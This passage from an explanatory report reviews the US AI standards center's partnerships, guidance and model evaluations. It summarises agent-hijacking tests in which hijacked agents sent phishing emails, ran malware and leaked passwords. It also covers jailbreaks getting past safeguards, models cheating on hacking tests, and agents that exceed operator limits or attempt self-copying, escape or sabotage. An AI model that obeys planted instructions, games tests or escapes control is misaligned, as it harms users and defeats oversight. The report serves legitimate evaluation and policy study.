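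The United States kept attending the network's meetings. It sent a representative to the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after Lutnick had told the center to resist foreign regulation. Staying in the network did not conflict with that instruction, because its members compare methods and publish advice but do not regulate anyone. This work gives the center a chance to promote American methods abroad.

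In December 2025 the center hosted the network in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. There the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the American and British members had already done with their own. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the United Kingdom had become the network's coordinator and attributed the changes to the network's evolving priorities.

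The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK institute explains that the guidance is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits a test's purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and find errors. It builds mainly on the center's draft guidelines for automated tests, so American staff shaped the network's methods even though Britain coordinates its work.

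Members from Singapore, Canada and France also wrote articles on open questions for the meeting. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should share their methods, withholding only details that would help an attacker or spoil the test. The center has stopped publishing its evaluations, so it falls short of that standard. The United States is still listed as a member of the network.

### The memorandum with the General Services Administration

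On 18 March 2026 the center announced its newest government partnership, a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA) concerning AI that agencies use themselves. GSA handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government and runs USAi, a secure platform where federal employees can try out AI models before their agencies decide what to buy.

The center is to supply software and advice for testing models on the platform. Its staff will help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and try models on real government work, according to GSA. The two also plan guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science in federal procurement through USAi* (2026) also lists tools for measuring how well a system performs after an agency adopts it. Neither announcement gives a date for any of these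 products.

The purpose and timing differ from those of the center's work with developers. Here, a "pre-deployment assessment" takes place before an agency starts using a system, which may already have been on sale for months. Assessors usually check whether the system does the job well and securely, and much less often whether it could help someone make a weapon.

The arrangement could still give the center some of the influence it lacks elsewhere, because developers want government customers and an agency can decline to buy a model that performs badly. That influence depends on agencies following the advice, which neither announcement requires.

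### Why the taskforce lasted best

TRAINS has survived with the fewest changes. National security was the one part of the institute's work that the new administration wanted to expand, so the taskforce did not need a new purpose. It also costs the center little to run, because the other members pay their own experts and need the results for their own work. The center mainly coordinates them.

The consortium was much harder to maintain, partly because it required so much administration. Every member has a separate legal agreement, which must name each person who takes part, even informally. When NIST changed the group's direction, it had to send an amendment to every member with an active agreement. The members also had many different interests, and no single member had much reason to keep the group going when NIST turned its attention elsewhere.

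The international network, by contrast, survived because other governments could do the work when the United States did less. It also has the best public record of the three, with a series of joint tests and a finished guide. But the American role has shrunk from hosting the launch and joining the first test to contributing methods and attending meetings, while the center still leads the TRAINS taskforce.

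Alongside the consortium, the center has separate agreements with organizations such as METR, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University, some of which are also consortium members. NIST says these agreements give it access to private benchmarks and to company data on how AI is spreading. An evaluator can share a secret test with the center under such an agreement, but could not safely share it with the consortium's 190 organizations, which include the developers whose models the test is meant to measure.

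## What became of the technical guidance?

The institute never finished its main guide for developers, which covered how to prevent the misuse of powerful models, and the center appears to have dropped it. Since the start of 2026, the center has published its own guidance, mostly on testing models and keeping AI agents under control. NIST's older AI guidance, which the institute did not write, is still in use.

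### How voluntary guidance gains force

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but others can make it binding. Defense Department contracts, for example, require companies that handle sensitive military information to follow NIST's rules for protecting it. A 2025 Texas law also lets a company avoid liability for a violation it finds through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. And a company can adopt a NIST guide as its own policy, which customers and auditors can then hold it to.

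NIST usually publishes a draft, invites comments for some weeks and then issues a final version. Anyone can use a draft, but a lawyer has little reason to write one into a contract while NIST may still change or abandon it.

### The misuse guide

The institute published two drafts of its main guide, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and January 2025. The guide concerns "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could do serious harm if misused, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It covers deliberate misuse, including the creation of child sexual abuse images and fake intimate pictures of real people, but not accidents.

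U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft, has seven objectives and 20 suggested practices:

| Objective | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse | Forecast the model's abilities, list who might misuse them and how, and estimate the risk |
| 2. Plan | Match safeguards to the expected abilities; set aside time and staff |
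| 3. Protect the model | Assess the risk of theft and secure the model against outsiders and insiders |
| 4. Measure the risk | Test dangerous abilities and have red teams attack the safeguards |
| 5. Reduce the risk before release | Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, then decide how to release the model |
| 6. Watch for misuse | Monitor use, respond to incidents, protect outside researchers and pay for reports of flaws |
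| 7. Disclose | Publish regular reports, share methods and report incidents |

Before training a model, the developer looks at similar models already in use and estimates what the new one will be able to do. For each danger, it then identifies the likely attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete and the tasks the model could help with. The relevant measure is the "marginal risk", the danger the model adds beyond what the attacker could already do with other tools.

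The developer starts with cheap automated tests and moves on to slower, more precise ones if the first tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Red teams should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If too much risk remains, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. The institute also suggested leaving a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after a model comes out.

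### How the second draft differed

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* attributes its revisions to comments from more than 70 experts. The institute added advice for cloud providers, app stores and others besides developers, and adapted the guide for open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also wrote long appendices on test methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks.

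Some of the advice became softer. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2024) advised developers to decide in advance how much misuse risk was unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat. The second draft instead advised them to match safeguards to a model's abilities. In the first draft, a risky release could be "modified, delayed, or canceled", but the second draft dropped cancellation. The first draft also advised developers to rely on outside experts for red-teaming, while the second treated independence as only one factor in choosing a team.

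The loss of the thresholds matters most. Outsiders can see when a developer crosses a limit it has published, but a developer that only has to explain why its safeguards are adequate can adjust the explanation after seeing the test results. The institute did keep some firm advice. It still says developers that depend on keeping a model secret should adjust or halt its development if the risk of theft grows too high.

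All these changes date from the Biden administration. They seem to have satisfied groups with different aims. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger regulation, welcomed the wider guidance for the supply chain.

### A guide left as a draft

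Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and there is no public sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal. A year later, when NIST officials described the center's guidelines to the agency's outside advisers, they covered the next three documents in the same numbered series but did not mention AI 800-1.

The numbering of a newer NIST series is another clue to whether the agency has replaced its guide, AI 800-1. When NIST revised AI 100-2, an older catalog of attacks on AI, it renumbered the document SP 2400-102. AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801 under the same pattern, but in November 2026 NIST gave that number to a draft on a narrower subject. NIST may have replaced the guide, or it may only have started numbering again from one.

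Trump repealed Biden's executive order five days after the second draft came out, removing one of the guide's three stated foundations. Another, the National AI Initiative Act, remained in force, so NIST could have finished the work. The sections on weapons and hacking would also have suited the center's new mandate. The advice to delay a risky release was harder to reconcile with the administration's wish for speed, which may be why the center turned to testing methods instead.

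### Synthetic content and NIST's older work

NIST issued the final version of its guidance on AI-generated content, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. It surveys ways to label and detect such content, including watermarks, records of where a file came from and detection software. It compares these techniques but does not set a standard that a company could pass or fail.

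The center has no task in this area, but NIST still works on it. Its Guardians of Forensic Evidence program tests software for detecting deepfakes. As of March 2026, NIST planned to release its first tools and test data that September, so that forensic examiners could assess deepfakes consistently and courts could rely on the results. The release would help judges decide whether a recording is genuine but would do little for people who come across fakes online.

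Several other documents that people associate with the institute came from elsewhere in NIST. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, is older than the institute. It organizes the work of AI users and developers into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which the institute also used in its first misuse draft. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists the framework's Generative AI Profile among three documents that NIST finished on the day it released that draft.

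The framework is still in force, but NIST is revising it. The AI Action Plan calls for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but does not ask NIST to abandon its method. An anonymous website's guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, found no revised draft by April 2026, and in late September NIST still listed the framework on its main AI page.

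NIST has also continued its catalog of attacks. It released a new draft on 9 November, with an index of attacks on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Hamin (2026) writes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that it is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

### What the center has written

The center's own guidance began with how to test models:

| Document | Subject | Status |
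|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models | Draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for analyzing test results | Published by March 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment | Published by March 2026 |
| Key practices on incidents | Agents that exceed their instructions | Published October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift, the help AI gives its users | Draft; comments close 22 February 2027 |

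AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that software can run and score without a human judge. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three aims for it: tests that measure what they are supposed to, openly reported methods, and results that others can reproduce.

AI 800-3 addresses a common mistake in reading the scores. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions differs from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as the trade news site Executive Gov explains. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of a larger subject, a simple statistical estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole subject ranges from roughly 72% to 88%, so another model that scored 84% might be no better.

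NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of each AI model together. This method can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst has chosen the right assumptions. It lets a small testing office get more information from tests it has already run, at little extra cost.

AI 800-4 is more of a survey. According to NIST, it draws on workshops and a literature review to describe how organizations monitor deployed AI systems and what they find difficult.

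NIST announced the newest draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers measuring uplift directly, which Scale AI's chemistry benchmark could not do. In such a study, the comparison group has only its usual resources, such as the internet.

### The agent standards initiative

The center launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST wants people to be able to trust agents to act securely on their behalf, and wants agents from different companies to work together. The initiative has three parts: helping industry write standards, doing research and writing guidelines, and consulting the people affected.

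It built on a public request for information about agent security, which the center had issued in January. The center asked what new threats agents create, where ordinary cybersecurity falls short, and how to limit and monitor an agent's access to other systems. It received about 400 submissions and held a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools. By March it was planning guidelines on agent security and guidelines against distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's.

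Consultation on this scale is useful for a young technology because rules written too early could lock in the wrong design. But consultation is slow, and developers released agents without waiting for standards.

In October 2026, the center published more concrete advice in the form of ten voluntary practices, issued with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks through limits its operator set. For example, the agent might contact outsiders or move money without permission.

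The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict communication between agents and build a way to stop them quickly. The agencies also say developers should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often. After an incident, they advise developers to preserve the evidence, make sure containment works before restarting the agents, notify the government and share information with the public.

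### What carried over from the institute

The center's documents repeat much of the institute's advice, often for a different danger:

| Subject | Institute, January 2025 | Center, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk | Compare the model with tools an attacker already has | A separate draft on measuring uplift |
| Model weights | Prevent theft by outsiders and insiders | Restrict ways for agents to copy the weights |
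| Drills | Consider practicing the response to misuse | Practice the response to agents that exceed their limits |
| Outside experts | Consider independence when choosing red teams | Work with independent auditors and evaluators |
| Incidents | Share verified reports with other developers and incident databases | Notify the government, affected parties and the public |
| Release decisions | Modify or delay a release that is too risky | No guide on this subject |
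| Sexual images | Covered as a form of misuse | No guide on this subject |

The biggest loss is the advice on release decisions. The institute tied its tests to the developer's decision about whether to release a model, and advised developers on what to publish about that decision. The center explains how to run a good test and what to do when an agent gets out of control, but none of its 2026 documents covers when a model is too dangerous to release. It has also not replaced the institute's advice that developers promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

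The center has, however, gone further on loss of control than the institute's main guide, AI 800-1, which covered people misusing models and left out accidental harm. The October practices cover agents that act against their operators' wishes without an outsider attacking or tricking them. By late 2026 the center was treating loss of control as a practical security problem, although its mandate to study "demonstrable" risks had seemed to exclude the subject.

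### The Information Technology Laboratory's share

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which is separate from CAISI, is responsible for much of the agency's AI work. NIST officials said in March 2026 that CAISI evaluates frontier models and writes guidelines for the people who build and test them, while ITL works on the trustworthiness of AI more generally and on technical standards for organizations of all kinds.

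ITL's standards work includes "zero drafts", early texts that NIST writes and hands to private standards bodies to complete. NIST has released outlines of two, on testing AI and on documenting datasets and models. ITL also measures how well systems generate and detect text, images, video and code. NIST has drafted a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and stopping attacks that use AI.

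NIST has also written evaluation guidance for organizations with more ordinary needs than a frontier developer's. It published a draft on 7 August 2026, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own assessments, so a hospital and a bank could follow it and end up with different tests.

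In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This is probably the program that NIST describes as a "sequestered testbed" for researchers, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. Like the center's private benchmarks, sequestered data are withheld from developers, but the platform is a separate program that does not depend on the center's small staff.

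The two offices also share work. One speaker from ITL and one from the center gave the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents attended by more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents among the next steps. The center's October practices already build on that guide, so the center did not have to write basic security advice from scratch.

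If the center closed, ITL could maintain the risk framework, the attack catalog and the cybersecurity guides. It would have more trouble replacing guidance that depends on testing unreleased models.

### Who uses the guidance

The best evidence that the guidance is used comes from abroad. The international network's guide to good practice, available as Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents, including how to set up the software around a model and the closed environment it runs in. It also cites METR's protocol and academic work on this.

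Researchers have also tried to improve that draft. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the center by a group at Princeton University, presents the group's findings on the reliability of agents. Such comments, like the 400 submissions on agent security, show that experts consider the center worth their time, but not that a developer has changed how it tests a model.

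The October practices may be tried earlier, because the companies that signed the White House accord have internal standards due by 31 January 2027 and could base them on these practices.

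## Does the center still test frontier models?

The center still tests frontier models, but the public can see only part of the work. Since June 2025, every evaluation of a named model that it is known to have published has been of a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. The evidence that it tests unreleased American models comes mainly from NIST's general statements and from the developers. In 2024, the institute published two tests of American models in detail.

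### The two published tests of 2024

The US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They published the results about four weeks after the first release and two weeks after the second. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 test left out safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they gave the developer their initial findings before the release.

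The testers had only "a limited period of access" to each model and did not say how many days. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might have limited the model's performance. They fixed those faults and then ran the full set.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output, and this repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at every task and passed a task if any attempt succeeded, which is sensible because an attacker can usually try again easily.

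| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for a professional with 1–3 years' experience | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
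| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

Two figures appear for o1 because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report its score inconsistently, as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. Scores from the two reports are not comparable. Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in the first report, but none of the comparison models in the second, including Sonnet, scored above 49%. The institute had probably changed the test or the way it counted attempts.

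For biology, the institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills that includes scores from human experts. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, but matched them on reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it slightly beat them, but only when it could use ordinary bioinformatics software. A test that withholds such tools can therefore make a model look less capable than it would be in a laboratory.

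The institute improved this test for o1 by rewriting 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, so some of the earlier success had evidently come from ruling out wrong options.

Specialists from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency also read records of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. It solved 45% of the challenges, but there were only 40, so the standard error was about eight percentage points and its lead over the other models was uncertain.

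The most worrying result was that publicly available jailbreaks got past Sonnet's safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts. The UK institute had similar success with public and private methods. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found the biology and safeguard results alarming. The concern about safeguards was fair, though the institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. The biology results are weaker evidence of danger, because LAB-Bench covers ordinary research and the US institute did not test knowledge of biological weapons.

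Both reports warn against treating the results as a judgment on whether a model is safe to release. The testers had little time and expected users to find better techniques than theirs. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, and they could only partly correct this.

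For biology, the institute recommended uplift studies in a real laboratory. NIST released its draft guidance on such studies two years after the first of these reports.

### Hijacked agents and the first DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the center used the institute's work on agent hijacking in its first large evaluation of Chinese models. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

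Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. How often the attacks work can't be worked out from the ratio alone, because success rates of 1% and 12% would produce the same ratio as 8% and 96%.

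In the center's jailbreaking test, which used one common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. The 8% rate does not mean that American models are secure against a skilled attacker, who would try more than one method.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

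Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and in the autumn of 2025 the evaluation's results supported him on capability and security. The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, so evidently many users considered them good enough.

### Four more Chinese models

The center has since published evaluations of four more Chinese models, all of them open-weight or about to become so:

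| Model and developer | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 12 December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best American models |

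When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its security was mixed, though NIST reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. However, people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, so this result mainly matters to businesses that build products on the model.

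The center tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute, as the US institute had tested Sonnet and o1. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, which the best American models achieved on about half of the tasks.

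The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

One success in ten is enough to concern the owner of a small, badly protected network, because an attacker can keep trying. But the simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the target.

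Members of Congress have used these results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued in a letter that the center's published work helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited the Kimi K3 test in a letter to the Commerce Department three weeks after the test came out.

Budd wrote on 26 June because of reports that the administration had ordered the center to stop publishing its findings. The center released its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results after his letter, so it did not stop publishing at once. The Kimi K3 assessment is the latest evaluation of a named model that the center is known to have released.

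### How to read the "eight months" result

The finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier condenses thousands of answers into one number. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects:

| Subject | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 285 difficult challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
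| Software engineering | A public benchmark | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | A private benchmark of rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | Two sets of expert-level questions | 79% and 96% | 72% and 91% | 74% and 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | One set of puzzles, not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | Three competition sets | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
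| **Combined score** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

A plain average would treat an easy question and a hard one alike. The center instead used a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from school and psychological testing. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

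If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. The center's software fitted θ and δ to all the recorded successes and failures, weighting the five subjects equally. It then converted the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 13 times as high. It should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on a harder one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time. To express the gap in months, the center looked for an American model with ability similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

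The formula describes a model's ability with one number, which works badly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model equals the American models in mathematics, nearly equals them in science and is far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. A company that wants help with mathematics would notice almost no gap, but a security agency would notice a much larger one than the average suggests.

The weighting also gives two benchmarks a lot of influence. Hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of the score and are each measured by a single benchmark, and they are two of DeepSeek's weakest results. The center ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the results for the rest with the same statistical model.

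### Is the comparison fair?

The German technology site The Decoder was skeptical of the result, writing in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that the center "likely has its own political agenda". It read the center's chart as showing a widening gap and pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. However, the center's text describes an American lead that tends to be roughly eight months and does not call the gap widening.

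CAISI anticipated the charge that it picked tests to suit its conclusion, so it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These are good precautions, but they do not settle which subjects the benchmarks should cover or how much each should count, and a different mix would have given a different number of months.

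V4 Pro did about as well as American models only two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. It did clearly worse on several that DeepSeek left out, including two whose questions are not public. This difference is a strong argument for government testing. Developers cannot easily train on private questions, which is also why Scale AI keeps its chemistry benchmark secret.

The center's other findings do not fit a simple political bias. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later, it estimated the American lead over GLM-5.2 at about six months overall and four in hacking. An office trying to exaggerate that lead would be unlikely to publish such estimates.

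The UK institute provides the best outside check. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, using short tasks and simulated networks. In July 2026 it reported on its blog that such models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes agree that American models lead, but the British figures suggest that the lead in hacking has shrunk.

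A more technical weakness is that CAISI limited every model to one million "weighted tokens" (a measure of how much text the model reads and writes) for each hacking challenge. Using the same limit keeps the comparison fair, but it can hide what a model would do with more time. UK AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. In the joint test of Kimi K3, models could use up to 100 million tokens on the simulated network.

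Models can also cheat on a test, and the UK institute found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. The center has published research on the problem too, as NIST notes on the center's main page. Finding such cases is a lot of work for an office of perhaps 30 people, because staff have to read records of what the model did, which IFP says can run to hundreds of pages.

Jake Taylor, a physicist who now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that benchmarks for powerful systems should be public and interpretable. Publishing methods and results would meet much of this demand, but some questions should stay private, because private questions proved so useful in the DeepSeek case.

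### Which American models has the center tested?

NIST's most specific claim, made in May 2026, is that the center had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not name the models or explain what counts as one evaluation, so several of the 40 might be of different versions of the same model.

The public evidence about American models varies in strength:

| Test | Evidence | Status |
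|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before release | Full reports by both institutes | Confirmed |
| Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before release | Anthropic's account | Confirmed |
| Security of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's account | Confirmed |
| Released American models, for comparison with Chinese ones | The center's published scores | Confirmed |
| Unreleased American models in 2026 | NIST's count, without names | Confirmed in general, not for any particular model |
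| Unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | Their testing agreements of May 2026 | Inferred |

Developers' documents used to help show who had tested a model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which accompanied the upgraded Sonnet in 2024, named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes as testers. No release document from 2026 has been confirmed to name the center as a tester of a particular model.

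For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. At least one of the two institutes therefore still had special access in July 2026. This suggests that developers were cooperating, but it does not prove that CAISI saw the models before their release.

At the end of September, NIST still listed pre-deployment evaluations among the center's current work. But the center may no longer be the government's main tester of models' hacking ability. Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of that ability, as Budd pointed out in his letter.

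Outsiders know little about how the government conducts these reviews. In September it released 132 pages of records about its evaluation framework after the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to take such a system's results on faith.

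The Federation of American Scientists went further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), describing safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. That overlooks the UK institute, which published its own evaluations of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The description is more accurate for the United States, where the government has published nothing comparable on those models.

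### What changed in subjects, speed and depth

The center's published evaluations cover a different set of subjects from the institute's:

| Subject | The institute | The center |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Sonnet and o1 | All five published evaluations |
| Laboratory biology | Sonnet and o1 | Not in the DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi results |
| AI development | Sonnet and o1 | Not in the DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi results |
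| Jailbreaks and other safeguard failures | Sonnet | The first DeepSeek evaluation, GLM-5.2 and, for hacking only, Kimi K3 |
| Agent hijacking | January 2025 tests | The first DeepSeek evaluation and GLM-5.2 |
| Censorship and propaganda | None | The first DeepSeek evaluation and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Cost and popularity | None | One or both in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 evaluations |

The center probably still tests models on biology but does not publish the results. It has a team for chemical and biological testing, and it chose chemistry for the benchmark it developed with Scale AI. The UK institute withheld its biology results even in 2024. There is less reason to think the center still privately tests how well models can do AI research, since NIST does not mention such tests in its description of the center's teams. Ending these tests would be a significant loss, because a model that speeds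 up AI research could shorten the time governments have to prepare for the next model.

The UK institute publishes on many more subjects than the center does. Its work since the start of 2025 includes tests of whether models can copy themselves, escape from a closed test environment or sabotage safety research. These tests concern loss of control over AI, which the center has addressed in its guidance on incidents but not in its published model evaluations.

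The center has become faster, at least when it needs to be. It published results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release and on GLM-5.2 after 31 days, about the same as the 28 days for Sonnet. It published the Kimi K3 results after seven days, before the planned release of the model's weights. The speed made the testing less thorough. The testers ran only a selection of hacking tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and based K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

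The tests are also harder. In 2024 a non-expert or a junior professional could do most of the UK institute's hacking tasks, and the US institute used puzzles from public competitions. By 2026 models were attacking whole simulated networks and recent flaws in real browser software. The US institute's older tests would be of little use now. According to CAISI, GPT-5 had scored 73.5% on the institute's 40 public challenges by late 2025, compared with 45% for o1 a year earlier, though differences in method could account for part of the rise.

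The center now usually publishes less detail about its evaluations. The reports on Sonnet and o1 spent dozens of pages explaining the tools, prompts, scoring and known faults. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has a short technical appendix, and the Kimi K2 Thinking results fit on a single web page. The 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 is an exception. The statistics have improved, though, because a common scale lets the center compare models that were given different tests.

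### Has a test ever changed a release?

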